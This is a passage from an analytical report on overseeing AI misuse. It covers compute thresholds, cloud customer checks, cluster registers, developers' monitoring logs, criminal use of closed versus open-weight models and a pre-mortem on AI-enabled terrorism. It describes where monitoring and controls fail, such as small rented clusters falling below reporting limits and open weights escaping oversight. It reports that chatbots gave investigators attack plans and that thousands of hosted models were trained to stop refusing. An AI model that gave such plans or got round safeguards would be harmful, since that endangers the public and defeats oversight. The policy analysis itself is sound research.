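He favours acting before training mainly because use is much harder to control. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy. It also can't prove to other countries that it has deleted a model, because the files of even the largest open models are only about a terabyte and easy to copy.

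Barnett rates the possible failures of compute oversight by how easily governments could repair them. Governments can fix a monitoring system that someone has fooled, but he classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse because they can't make researchers forget a better training method. If this progress continues long enough, someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one gaming card, and he thinks oversight of compute would then probably be unworkable.

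Training thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses for inference. A model trained below the limit may become more capable if it can work on each problem for longer. But Barnett points out that a dangerous amount of inference might itself need a cluster large enough to monitor.

### Cloud customers and registered clusters

Cloud providers keep records of accounts and hours, so they are well placed to notice large amounts of inference on rented chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyber attacks. This was still a proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later. November's export rule covers only some of the largest foreign customers.

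A check triggered by size would miss most of the rented hardware in the table. Three servers for K3 contain 24 chips, while the limit in the export rule is about 750. An identity check on every rental would cover more of this hardware. If police traced an attack back to the provider, the check would give them the customer's name, provided it was real. It wouldn't reveal the crime in advance, because a customer who attacks a hospital and one who tests its defences may rent the same servers for the same number of hours.

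Reporting rules have covered only much larger clusters. Until it was revoked, President Biden's 2023 order required owners to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100's theoretical maximum is about 10¹⁵ at 16 bits, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 chips, or $3.4 billion of hardware. The 930 chips that could be used to read a country's messages would have been under 1% of that threshold.

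A register would have to start at about 20 H100s, which cost around $680,000, to include one private copy of K3. Many universities and ordinary companies own that many. A register is better suited to finding a secret training run than to finding misuse, and a government running its own surveillance cluster would be registering it with itself. Barnett expects some states to keep the chips in sensitive military data centres off any shared register.

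He also mentions a proposal to limit the total memory of any unmonitored cluster, which would make scattered training harder. The limit would also affect the use of very large models such as K3, but not of a model that fits on a gaming card.

### What developers' logs can show

Among these instruments, only logs record what a person asked for. They work for both a single request and many agents, provided the model is closed or a cooperative company hosts it.

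Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards, describes a full set of protections for closed models in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The developer can filter hazardous research out of the training data and train the model to refuse disguised requests. It can also monitor users' prompts, the model's answers and the whole series of actions an agent takes. By tracking accounts over time, it can give more attention to somebody who repeatedly asks about biohazards than to somebody who asks once. Casper thinks very few harmful actions would go undetected with the best current monitors.

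Actual products seem to do worse. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. This is compatible with Casper's claim, which is about what a developer could achieve by using every layer well. A company whose product gives a harmful answer may also still notice the user account that asked for it.

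The cost of training is a weak excuse for poor safeguards. Casper estimates that training a model to refuse disguised requests usually takes over a million chip-hours with current methods. At $2 an hour, a million chip-hours cost $2 million, or about 0.13% of a $1.5 billion training run. Lost sales may be a greater obstacle than compute, since Casper accepts that minimizing a model's risk makes it less useful to honest virologists.

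The law gives developers little guidance on ordinary misuse. California requires them to report critical incidents, and a fraud that cost one pensioner her savings would be far below that threshold. The company largely decides whether anyone tells the police about such a case.

### Which models criminals have used so far

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. It cites an Anthropic analysis of malware and stolen passwords, and a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. Criminals may prefer closed models because they are better and don't require users to have their own hardware. But the evidence comes largely from companies that can monitor use of their own closed models, so criminal use of open models may be undercounted.

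The distortion could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that developers notice one in ten of the criminals who use closed models, while the police trace one in a hundred of those who run open-weight models privately. If the records contain 90 criminals who used closed models and 10 who used open-weight models, the actual totals are 900 and 1,000. Closed models would then account for 90% of the documented cases, even though just over half of the criminals used open-weight models.

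Evidence from outside the company logs is scarce, but some of it suggests a preference for frontier systems. Homeland Security Newswire reports that a researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, in 2025 and early 2026. They described using major frontier systems to improve their weapons, study failed attacks and hide their activities. The interviewees were not identified through any developer's monitoring. However, their accounts go back to 2023, when the open alternatives were much weaker, and one group's habits may not be typical.

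Other offenders use both kinds of model. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes a 26-year-old accused of hacking several South Korean banks with a Chinese open-source AI tool and Anthropic's Claude Code. A separate group used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. In such cases, each developer sees only the part of the attack that passes through its own model.

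People who misuse AI probably do prefer closed models, but less strongly than the documented cases suggest, and the preference may already be fading. Britain's cyber security centre has seen more attacks using cheap open-weight models since September. RUSI wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to such models before serious criminals use them routinely.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an event. Casper told Harvard Gazette that he and his colleagues count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. California's law uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Casper thinks the model involved in a major attack will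 probably be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

The forecast rules out only well-protected closed models, so it is less bold than it sounds. It still matters for oversight, because a regulator can order the owner of a poorly protected closed model to improve its safeguards, whereas no owner can do this for an open-weight model that has already spread.

Casper estimates that open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier, and therefore expects one with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. The gap has been wider for long attacks, so the first open model to match those two on a benchmark may not match them when attacking a real network.

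Sites that distribute models could also act against misuse, regardless of how much compute it requires. Casper counts about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that people have trained to stop refusing requests. The site could remove these models without knowing anything about its users' hardware, but it could not remove copies already downloaded.
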